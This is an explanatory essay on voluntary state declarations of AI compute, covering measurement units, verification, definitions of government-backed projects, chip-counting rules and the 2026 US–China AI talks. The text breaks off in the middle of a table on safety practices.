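# Voluntary declarations of national AI compute and frontier AI projects

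## What a compute declaration is and why it is proposed

A compute declaration is a statement by one state to others about the hardware it holds for artificial intelligence. "Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the machines that supply it. Some researchers want declarations to also name the state's large data centers, the frontier AI projects its government backs, and the safety practices those projects follow. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A declaration is voluntary when no treaty requires the state to make it.

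A short one might look like this, for an invented state on 30 June of some year:

- **AI chips in the country:** 400,000 H100-equivalents, of which the government owns 30,000.
- **Data centers above 50,000 H100-equivalents:** three, with their locations. The largest holds 120,000 and has an electrical capacity of 100 megawatts.
- **Government-backed frontier projects:** one, which a national laboratory and a private company run together. It has the use of 100,000 H100s.
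- **Safety practices of that project:** tests before release for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a review of the results by an outside evaluator.

*The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centers are and how capable their internal models have become. The exchange would lay diplomatic groundwork for a later system of mutual checks and help each side judge whether the other is close to building catastrophically dangerous AI. It could get the two governments used to talking even if neither quite trusted the other's figures, but judging how close a rival is requires accurate ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a milder version, in which allied states share limited,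 aggregated data about data centers and cloud computing jobs.

### Chips, clusters and power

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. A server holds several chips, and a cluster is a set of servers linked by a network fast enough for them all to work on one job. A data center is the site that houses, powers and cools the machines. Because it may hold several clusters and a good deal of ordinary computing equipment, a list of data centers is a poor substitute for a count of chips.

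A raw count of chips can mislead because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The H100-equivalent corrects for this by converting each chip to the number of H100s with the same performance. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI, the research group behind the figure, derived it from financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies often don't disclose their exact sales.

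A state that declared only its largest data centers could leave out most of its compute. Barnett writes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, but "relatively few" must mean many more than a dozen. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large US data centers account for about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a sixth of the total chip makers had delivered by late 2025.

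Electrical power is the other common measure of size, and the one the industry tends to quote. By December 2025, for example, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) equates to more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. The complete site will cost $32 billion and need as much electricity as the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. It will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

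Abilene also shows how much a declared figure can depend on the unit. The world figures above imply about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 200 megawatts would correspond to roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, three times the number of physical chips at the site. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that a country could honestly declare the same site as either "100,000 chips" or "300,000 H100-equivalents".

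Estimating how many chips a site has from its power use requires several assumptions. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts the power of a whole facility at 20–50% above that of its computing equipment, because of cooling and other overhead, and average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. A site that draws 100 megawatts on average would therefore have a full capacity of 125–167 megawatts, with 83–139 megawatts of that for computing equipment. The top of that last range is two thirds higher than the bottom, and it doesn't yet account for the type of chip. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the chips themselves take only about 40% of the power in an AI data center.

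These figures also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that pace holds, the record will more than double in the year after a declaration is made.

### From a stock of chips to a training run

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit a huge amount of text and other data. This work is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so a developer might get 40% of the rated speed.

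Take the 100,000 H100s of the invented project and run them for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

One chip working alone would need nearly 25,000 years to do the same. Developers can't make up for a shortage of chips by waiting longer, either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have been lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year, but describes runs of more than a year as unlikely under current conditions. With training time limited, more computation has to come from more or faster chips.

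The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework set a threshold at 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes both. The hypothetical project's 3 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed both thresholds, passing the European one on its third day and the American one after about a month. Judging by hardware alone, a state with 100,000 H100s on one project could therefore train a model well above either threshold.

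A figure for a state's chip stock therefore puts a ceiling on what the state could train. Over a full year, the same chips yield about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and no single training run on them is likely to go much beyond that. A stock of 3,000 H100s would reach only 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. A low figure, if true, rules out larger training runs, at least for a state that doesn't rent chips abroad. A high figure is harder to interpret, because most of the chips may be busy answering customers' questions. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from the AI company Anthropic, lists the allocation of compute among uses as one of three things the public should be able to follow. Knowing that no single site is big enough for a given run doesn't help much either, because training can be split between clusters. Epoch AI notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's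 GPT-4.5 were each trained across several.

Capability is harder to infer from operations than operations are from chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end, 100,000 chips will do next year what would take 300,000 today. When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training (the first long pass over a mass of data) made up 90–99% of all training compute, and more of it reliably meant a stronger model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says this relationship is steadily breaking down, since developers now also rely on synthetic data, learning from other models' outputs and further training in reasoning. Even a direct measurement of pre-training would miss part of this. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities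 for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first pass, doesn't depend on the later stage that teaches it to write code or solve science problems.

Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. A state that declares very few chips could therefore still operate a dangerous model that it had stolen or that someone else had trained and released.

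### Declaring, verifying and limiting

A declaration is only a claim, and verification means checking it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean self-reported and divides verification into two tasks. The first is to establish that the declared uses of compute are what the state says they are. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses, which means accounting for how every known data center's time is used and then ruling out hidden data centers. For the invented state, an inspector could in principle do the first by examining the national project's 100,000 chips, but this would not show whether another 50,000 were running elsewhere.

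Larger sites are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. But 10,000 H100s running for 90 days produce 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the European threshold, so a cluster near the limit of detection could still exceed that threshold. Scher and colleagues also consider secret work on undeclared chips a significant challenge.

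A limit restricts what a state may do. The regime that Barnett describes, following Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, gather all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centers and track the production of new chips. It would need declarations, because monitors have to start from a list of sites. But a state can make a declaration without accepting any limits. The invented state, for example, could file its statement on 30 June and order another million chips on 1 July without breaking its word.

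A government sends an incident alert to another government only when something has gone wrong, whereas it makes a declaration on schedule whether or not anything has happened. An example of an incident alert system is the communication channel for AI-related incidents that China and the United States agreed to set up in September 2026, reported in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

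Diplomats would class a voluntary compute declaration as a confidence-building measure, a step that states take to reduce fear and misreading of each other without changing their forces, such as giving advance notice of a large military exercise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes these measures from traditional arms control because they aim to reduce risk "through transparency and cooperation rather than agreed limits and reductions". It concedes that the time for AI arms control may not have come, but recommends confidence-building as something the leading AI countries could do anyway. The reasoning is that a government that knows little about a rival's program will plan for the worst case, and the rival will then see its precautions as threats. A credible figure could interrupt this cycle, but it could also make things worse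 if it were higher than the rival had guessed, for example 400,000 chips instead of 200,000.

### Who would report, and who would believe it

No system in which states declare their compute to each other is publicly known as of early December 2026. Recent diplomacy has covered related subjects. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US–China dialogue on AI began in November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but its announced purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Britain wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The four guardrails in the Prime Minister's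 Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) would have AI developers disclose risks and report incidents, but they don't include compute reporting by governments.

The main questions about compute declarations are who would report, how truthfully, and whether anyone would believe them. Governments own so little of the hardware that it is unclear who should report. The United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and Google alone holds roughly a quarter of global AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. An American declaration would mostly describe private property, based on whatever the owners told the government. A state may also overstate its compute to deter a rival or understate it to avoid provoking one, and a rival who knows this has some reason to discount what it reads. With no compute declarations to study, the evidence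 on all three questions has to come from how states report other things, such as arms transfers, military budgets and plutonium.

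## What the proposals ask states to declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, contains the longest list of things for states to declare. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a ban on large training runs. The list is in an appendix that describes six stages, beginning with steps that need little trust. Scher and colleagues call the appendix a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. Their requests appear below alongside those of Barnett and of Baker and colleagues.

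| Proposal | What states declare | To whom | How often | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, stage one | Limited data on AI chips, other hardware and research | Unspecified | Unspecified | Preparing for later verification |
| Stage two, US and China | Purpose and capabilities of "high-consequence" AI systems, the hardware they run on, data center locations and capacities | Each other, in confidence | Once a year | Keeping rapid AI progress from looking like preparation for an attack |
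| Stage two, US and China | Notice of training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds | Each other | Before each one | The same |
| Stage two, other states | Number of data centers and large models above agreed thresholds | Other participating states | Unspecified | Extending the exchange beyond two countries |
| Barnett | Locations of major data centers, updates on internal AI capabilities | Rival powers, above all the US and China | Unspecified | Groundwork for verification, and judging how close a rival is to dangerous AI |
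| Baker and colleagues | Uses of large-scale compute, including models, data, code and test results | Whoever verifies the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Giving verifiers claims to check |

The yearly exchange between the US and China is the broadest proposal, but as worded it describes particular systems and sites without giving a national total of chips, so the invented state's 400,000 H100-equivalents would not appear in it. Each country would learn about the 100,000 chips behind the other's national project, and perhaps about its largest data centers, but would have to guess at the rest. The exchange also leaves out algorithms and model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

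A 90-day training run could start and finish between two yearly reports, which is presumably why the plan adds advance notice of large runs. How much the notice reveals depends on the threshold for a large run, which Scher and colleagues don't specify at this stage of the plan. The treaty at the end of the plan does set limits, prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval above 10^22. The hypothetical project's run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be 300 times the size at which the prohibition begins.

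Barnett does not set a schedule or format. The unusual item on his list is the update on internal capabilities, meaning what a country's unreleased models can do. Governments can report this only if they know it, so he would also have them require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. Even an honest update might be hard to interpret, because benchmarks often miss important capabilities and, as he writes, their results are difficult to translate into a level of risk. The draft treaty separately recommends that countries with sizable AI capabilities share the locations of large data centers now. Barnett is one of its four authors, so the overlap between the two proposals is not independent support for either.

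Baker and colleagues ask how one state could confirm that another had complied with a rule both had already agreed on, for example that developers must test a frontier model for its usefulness to weapons builders before releasing it widely. The state would declare what thousands of chips did over several months: which model they trained, on what data, and how it scored on the tests. Baker and colleagues would prefer states to do this through technology that protects the model and data from the verifier. Such a declaration goes well beyond a voluntary one, and much of the equipment for checking it doesn't exist yet.

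By the end of the staged plan, declarations would be compulsory there too. Anyone with a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to report it to the national authorities. A new international body would receive states' declarations and pass them all on, unfiltered, to the US and China, so a third country that joined would in effect be reporting to both.

An earlier list of confidence-building measures left compute out. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to draw one up. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, report what the participants chose:

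- crisis hotlines
- sharing of information about incidents
- published descriptions of models and their risks
- labels and watermarks for AI-generated content
- joint testing and crisis exercises
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

Shoker and colleagues mention reports on weapon transfers and exchanges of data on troop movements as precedents, but they observe that states often resist agreements that demand too much transparency about national capabilities. They argue that safety research is separate enough from performance research for rivals to share the first and withhold the second. By that reasoning, a state would publish its testing practices more readily than its chip count.

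### Why declare before there are limits

Starting early gives inspectors a baseline to compare later figures against, collected before a ban gives violators a strong reason to hide chips. Scher and colleagues want states to use their intelligence services and voluntary information sharing to estimate the location and size of other countries' clusters before any treaty takes effect. If a state declared 400,000 chips in 2027 and 250,000 in 2029, it would have to explain whether it had sold, scrapped or moved the other 150,000.

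Early declarations are a less reliable basis for inspections if states expect a ban. Barnett warns that governments expecting one might stockpile compute, and that some may have large numbers of chips in military data centers that they won't open to tracking. A government that has read all six stages knows that inspectors could later use its early declarations as their list, so it has a reason to leave things out. States would probably report more honestly if declarations weren't tied to a planned ban, but those declarations would also do less to prepare for one.

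Another argument for declarations is that they build habits. Shoker and colleagues note that confidence-building measures can start small and grow into formal rules, and that they suit governments unwilling to stake their credibility on a treaty. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact between the US and Chinese governments. Even a poor first declaration would force officials to settle on a unit of measurement, a reporting date and a form, which other countries could then copy. I would not expect much more from it, but this benefit does not depend on whether the figures are right.

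The most ambitious claim is that declarations can correct exaggerated fears. A recent near miss shows how serious a misreading can be. Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), retells a CNN report about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. A US intelligence analyst's chatbot had produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst realised that the chatbot's report was baseless.

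A compute declaration would not have helped, since the mistake concerned a ship's cargo. It could correct only a narrower kind of error, in which one government overestimates another's AI program. Outsiders do make this kind of error about companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models. The correction was not especially reassuring, because it meant a developer could build a frontier model with fewer chips than people had thought.

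### Falling compute requirements

*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家), reports McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These include some that advanced the frontier, and some took far less. He attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. The main objection to compute declarations is that if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a declared stock of chips rules out fewer capabilities each year.

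How fast this happens depends on a number that nobody knows well. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP is the work of about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Here is what happens to that number of chips at the two ends of Barnett's range:

| | 3-fold fall each year | 60-fold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 32,000 chips | 32,000 chips |
| After one year | 11,000 chips | 540 chips |
| After two years | 3,600 chips | 9 chips |

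The job would fit below the draft treaty's 16-chip reporting floor in less than two years at the faster rate, and in about seven at the slower one. Real progress won't be this smooth, and a gain measured on large training runs may not carry over fully to tiny ones. But even the slower rate is a problem for a state that wants to reassure others by declaring a low figure. With 3,000 H100s, it could not train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP even in a full year, but a year later the same chips could train an equally capable one.

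backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the claim covers most of the year's Claude models, which leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. Nesov's example is Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models. If it took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still take 10^26. Both of those inputs are guesses, and the reply only buys time, since another threefold gain would bring the figure down again.

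I find a different reply more convincing, which is that the efficiency gains themselves take compute. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work by both people and AI systems. If a developer doubles its research compute and leaves labor unchanged, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.4. With ten times the compute, progress is 2.8 times as fast. METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra research compute that Anthropic would have had good reason to add. The exponents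 are assumptions, though he says the main result doesn't depend on this particular equation.

If this is roughly right, a state's chip stock gives some indication of how quickly it can improve its methods, as well as of the largest model it can train today. The link is stronger because the AI systems that do research also run on chips. McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research. He advises regulators to lower the threshold for large developers' models from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and to consider capabilities and the speed of AI research as well.

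Comparisons between states may also be more reliable than absolute figures. If a new method spreads to everyone, a country with 400,000 chips still has twice the capacity of one with 200,000. The comparison fails if one side keeps the method secret, which may well happen. According to IT之家, Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

The objection mainly weakens declarations of low chip totals, which need frequent updates and some account of what the state's models can do. High totals remain informative. Barnett and Scher et al. both ask states to declare capabilities as well as hardware.

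States could also report pre-training loss. Unlike a chip count, it improves when algorithms improve. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and that none cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

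In the closest precedent so far for the proposed exchange, one AI company published sensitive figures about itself and a rival responded with its own, without a treaty. This doesn't show that governments would do the same. A company can benefit from looking efficient to customers and investors, but a government that reveals the state of its best models may only help an adversary.

### The US–China talks of 2026

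The US and China now have a forum where they could discuss declarations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that their first AI dialogue was part of the trade talks held in the US that September. Treasury Secretary Bessent gives November as the start, so the two governments may be counting different meetings.

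Later in September, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. Kelly and colleagues note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House then said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

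The incident channel has run into difficulty over agreeing on definitions, and declarations would too. 虎嗅网 describes the channel as still a concept in late September, with no agreement on who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. China wanted reciprocity, so that one side would not control the definition. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not make clear who would staff the channel or how an alert would be handled. A compute declaration would need many more definitions, starting with what counts as an AI chip.

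Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is also the usual argument for confidence-building measures. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The exchange on testing is the item on the published agenda closest to a declaration. It would cover safety practices, the last line of the invented state's report, but none of the lines about chips.

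The November meeting in Shenzhen produced little that is specific on AI beyond the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not explain what they are. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions a joint action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Such a plan could in principle include data exchanges, but the published accounts of the talks mention no exchange of compute figures.

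Chips did come up, as goods the US restricts. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said export controls were not on the September agenda. After Shenzhen, Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department had tightened its rules that week, including for foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

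These controls give China a reason not to declare its compute. An accurate total would help Washington judge how well the controls are working, and a list of the foreign data centers that Chinese developers use would show it where to tighten them. China might reasonably ask for some relief from the controls in return for this information, but Bessent has described the limit on chip sales as a "very firm line".

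## Deciding which projects, chips and safety practices count

The invented state declared 400,000 H100-equivalents and one government-backed frontier project. Another official, filling in the same form just as honestly, could have written 250,000 chips and four projects. Before two countries can compare their declarations, they must agree on what counts as government backing, which country a chip belongs to and which speed rating to use.

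### Six tests for government backing

A frontier project might count as government-backed under any of these tests:

- **Ownership:** the state owns the developer or its chips, or more than a set share of them.
- **Funding:** public money pays for more than a set share of the cost.
- **Direction:** officials choose what the project works on, or can stop it.
- **Privileged compute:** the state supplies chips, land, power or permits on terms that other developers can't get.
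- **Military or intelligence use:** the armed forces or spy agencies use the models.
- **Training compute:** the project can train models above a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP, whoever pays for it.

Training compute measures size and not backing, but it spares governments an argument about money and control.

The choice of which projects count determines whether a declaration covers cases such as these four. In the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, the US Department of Energy is building an AI platform for science around its national laboratories. Stargate is a private data center venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House in January 2025. Shanghai's city government supports the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that trains its own large models. The EU's planned AI gigafactories are public-private computing centers that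 would each have about 100,000 advanced chips.

The fifth is Stargate UAE, a ten-square-mile campus. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes it as funded and built by G42, an Emirati AI company that the state effectively controls.

| | Ownership | Funding | Direction | Privileged compute | Military or intelligence use | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely | Unclear |
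| Stargate (US) | No | No | No | Arguably | Arguably | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU gigafactory | In part | In part | In part | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if built as planned |
| Stargate UAE | Yes, through G42 | Yes, through G42 | In part | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if built as planned |

Under an ownership test, the United States would declare the Genesis Mission but not Stargate, including its huge site in Abilene. A test of training compute would include Stargate and every large private developer in the country. An American negotiator worried about Chinese state laboratories would prefer the ownership test, while a Chinese negotiator worried about OpenAI would prefer almost any other test.

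The percentage that makes the funding test look more objective is often impossible to work out. Chavez examines four deals between American companies and Gulf states, and in three of them the total investment or each partner's share of it is not public. For Stargate UAE, the percentage also depends on the ownership test, because the public share is close to 100% if G42 counts as part of the state and close to zero if it doesn't. MGX, a state-backed investment company from Abu Dhabi, is a founding investor in the American Stargate, so the UAE might have to declare a project in Texas if any public money were enough to make a project count.

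If countries declared only the projects they direct, and "direction" meant deciding what to train, the UAE could leave its largest AI site, Stargate UAE, off its list of projects. Chavez expects the UAE to provide land, capital and hosting for the site, while OpenAI and other American firms supply and run the models.

Privileged compute is the broadest test of whether a government backs a project, and the hardest to limit. Many governments offer data centers tax breaks or faster permits, which could count. Stargate UAE also needs American export licenses for its chips, which the United States had not yet granted when Chavez wrote in October 2025. A license that most buyers can't get is a kind of privileged access, so on a literal reading the United States would be backing an Emirati project if it granted them. Governments would need to set a minimum, for example by counting only chips that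 the state pays for or reserves for the project.

Military use matters most to a rival and is the least likely to be declared. The category is also broad, because armed forces buy ordinary commercial models. OpenAI has contracts with the Pentagon, so all of its training would count as military if having any military customer were the test. A narrower test would count only models that a developer trains or adapts for the armed forces, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if a country left one out.

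Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN is a much clearer case of a state project. The country's Public Investment Fund owns the company, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. HUMAIN plans to run its own "AI factories", and Saudi officials describe the first as a sovereign asset for training national models. It meets the tests of ownership and direction on almost any reading. The first phase is 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each is equivalent to two or three H100s, together they could perform between 1.1 and 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That is only just above the American threshold, even though this is one of the plainest examples of a state project.

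Deciding which projects count is difficult partly because several of these "projects" are data centers. A gigafactory may host dozens of customers who each train something different, and OpenAI and others will run their models at Stargate UAE. Both belong in the list of data centers. The list of projects should include only organised efforts to build a model, such as the Shanghai laboratory's. A developer that trains a frontier model in a gigafactory would then be listed as a project with privileged compute, and the gigafactory would be listed once, as a data center.

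Governments could also avoid settling on one definition by listing every effort in the country that trains above an agreed threshold and giving each one's result on the other five tests. The American list would include OpenAI, with "no" under ownership and "yes" under military use, and readers could decide whether that amounts to government backing. This would work better than a yes-or-no label, though it would need a separate way to include state projects below the threshold. Governments would also have to keep lowering the threshold as training requires less compute.

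### Whose chips are they?

A country can honestly declare very different totals depending on whether it counts chips by territory or by owner, as the UAE's planned imports show. Chavez reports a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. About 100,000 would go to systems that G42 operates, and 400,000 to American firms such as Microsoft and Oracle for their data centers in the UAE. Counting by territory would add up to 500,000 chips a year to the UAE's total, while counting by owner would add about 100,000 and put the other 400,000 in the American declaration.

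A third option is to count rented chips toward the renter's country. Suppose an American company owns 50,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi. It rents 20,000 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI lab and 30,000 to European companies.

| Counting by | UAE | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| User | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 30,000 |

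Without lying, governments could declare a total of zero for these 50,000 chips if each picked the rule that gave it the lowest figure, or 150,000 if each picked the rule that gave it the highest.

The best counting rule depends on which risk concerns the reader. A count by territory covers the chips a government could seize or order its companies to use in a crisis. A count by owner roughly indicates who could cut off access from abroad, although a different company may operate the chips. In Microsoft's partnership with G42, for example, Microsoft runs its cloud inside data centers that G42 owns. A count by user comes closest to showing who is training models now. It also includes chips that a state rents abroad, which a count by territory would miss.

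American export controls recently moved toward counting computing power by who uses it. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, had held since 2009 that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. A Chinese company that needed a license to buy an advanced chip could therefore use the same chip remotely in a third country.

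BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November. Chip exports now need a license if the exporter knows that a data center will use the chips to provide a significant volume of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the data center is. The Singapore subsidiary in the example would count as Chinese because of its parent.

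The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, that many chips would need slightly more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The Chinese lab's 20,000 chips would total 26 times the threshold.

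Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out two further provisions that a declaration could borrow:

- **Linked sites:** BIS adds together the compute a customer uses at data centers that share work over a network. A lab can't stay under the threshold by renting 500 chips at each of ten linked sites.
- **Changes of use:** the license requirement also applies if a data center starts serving a Chinese customer long after it bought the chips.

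A declaration that counts each user's chips on a single date can miss large training runs. A lab could rent 20,000 chips from January to May to train a model and have none on 30 June, the declaration date. The count should therefore cover the whole reporting period, for example as an average number of chips or a total of chip-hours.

The rule is still a poor substitute for a count. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for customers and run on the same kinds of chips. The rule also covers only hardware under American controls, so a Chinese company's use of Huawei chips in Malaysia would not show up. Because data centers must investigate who owns their customers, the information ends up with American companies and officials. It could help Washington check a Chinese figure, but it would not help Beijing produce that figure or check an American one.

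A territorial total is probably the best main figure, because the host government has legal power over the site and the site is visible to foreign satellites. Each state could then add two lines, one for chips its companies own abroad and one for chips they rent abroad. In the example above, the UAE would report 50,000 on its territory, the United States 50,000 owned abroad and China 20,000 rented abroad. Readers could match the three entries and would know not to add them up.

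### One set of chips, four speeds

A state that declares its total in operations per second has to choose a number format, because a chip can do more calculations per second when each number is stored in fewer bits. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but AI models tolerate much less precision, and developers commonly train them in 16-bit or 8-bit formats.

Some chips also have a shortcut called sparsity. If at least two of every four numbers in a block are zero, the chip skips them and its rated speed doubles. Manufacturers like to advertise this figure, but most training runs can't use the shortcut. At Nvidia's published speeds, 100,000 H100s come out like this:

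| Format | One H100, trillion FLOP/s | 100,000 H100s, exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 6.7 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 99 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 198 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 396 |

Two states with identical hardware could thus declare 99 and 396 exaFLOP/s. The number format and sparsity each account for a factor of two. A third state with the same hardware might declare 6.7 if it passed the form to its national supercomputing center, where 64-bit is the usual standard. A rival that took all three figures at face value would think the largest program was nearly 60 times the size of the smallest.

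The TPP measure largely removes the effect of the format. Multiplying 989 by 16 bits gives 15,824, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives 15,832. BIS uses the highest result for each chip and ignores sparsity, so an exporter gains nothing by quoting a slower format. H100-equivalents can also largely remove this effect if everyone agrees on one format for comparing other chips with the H100.

The safest declaration would list the number of chips of each model, such as "60,000 H100s and 40,000 GB200s", and let readers convert the counts to a common unit. Such a list is unambiguous, and analysts can redo the conversion if they change their minds about how the chips compare. This works less well for chips that a country designs for itself and doesn't sell abroad. Outsiders might have no independent speed rating for those, so the state would have to declare each chip's performance as well as the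 number it holds.

### What to say about safety

Almost any developer could write the last line of the invented declaration, with its tests before release and its outside evaluator. A more useful entry would give a reader something to check:

| Subject | Vague entry | Checkable entry |
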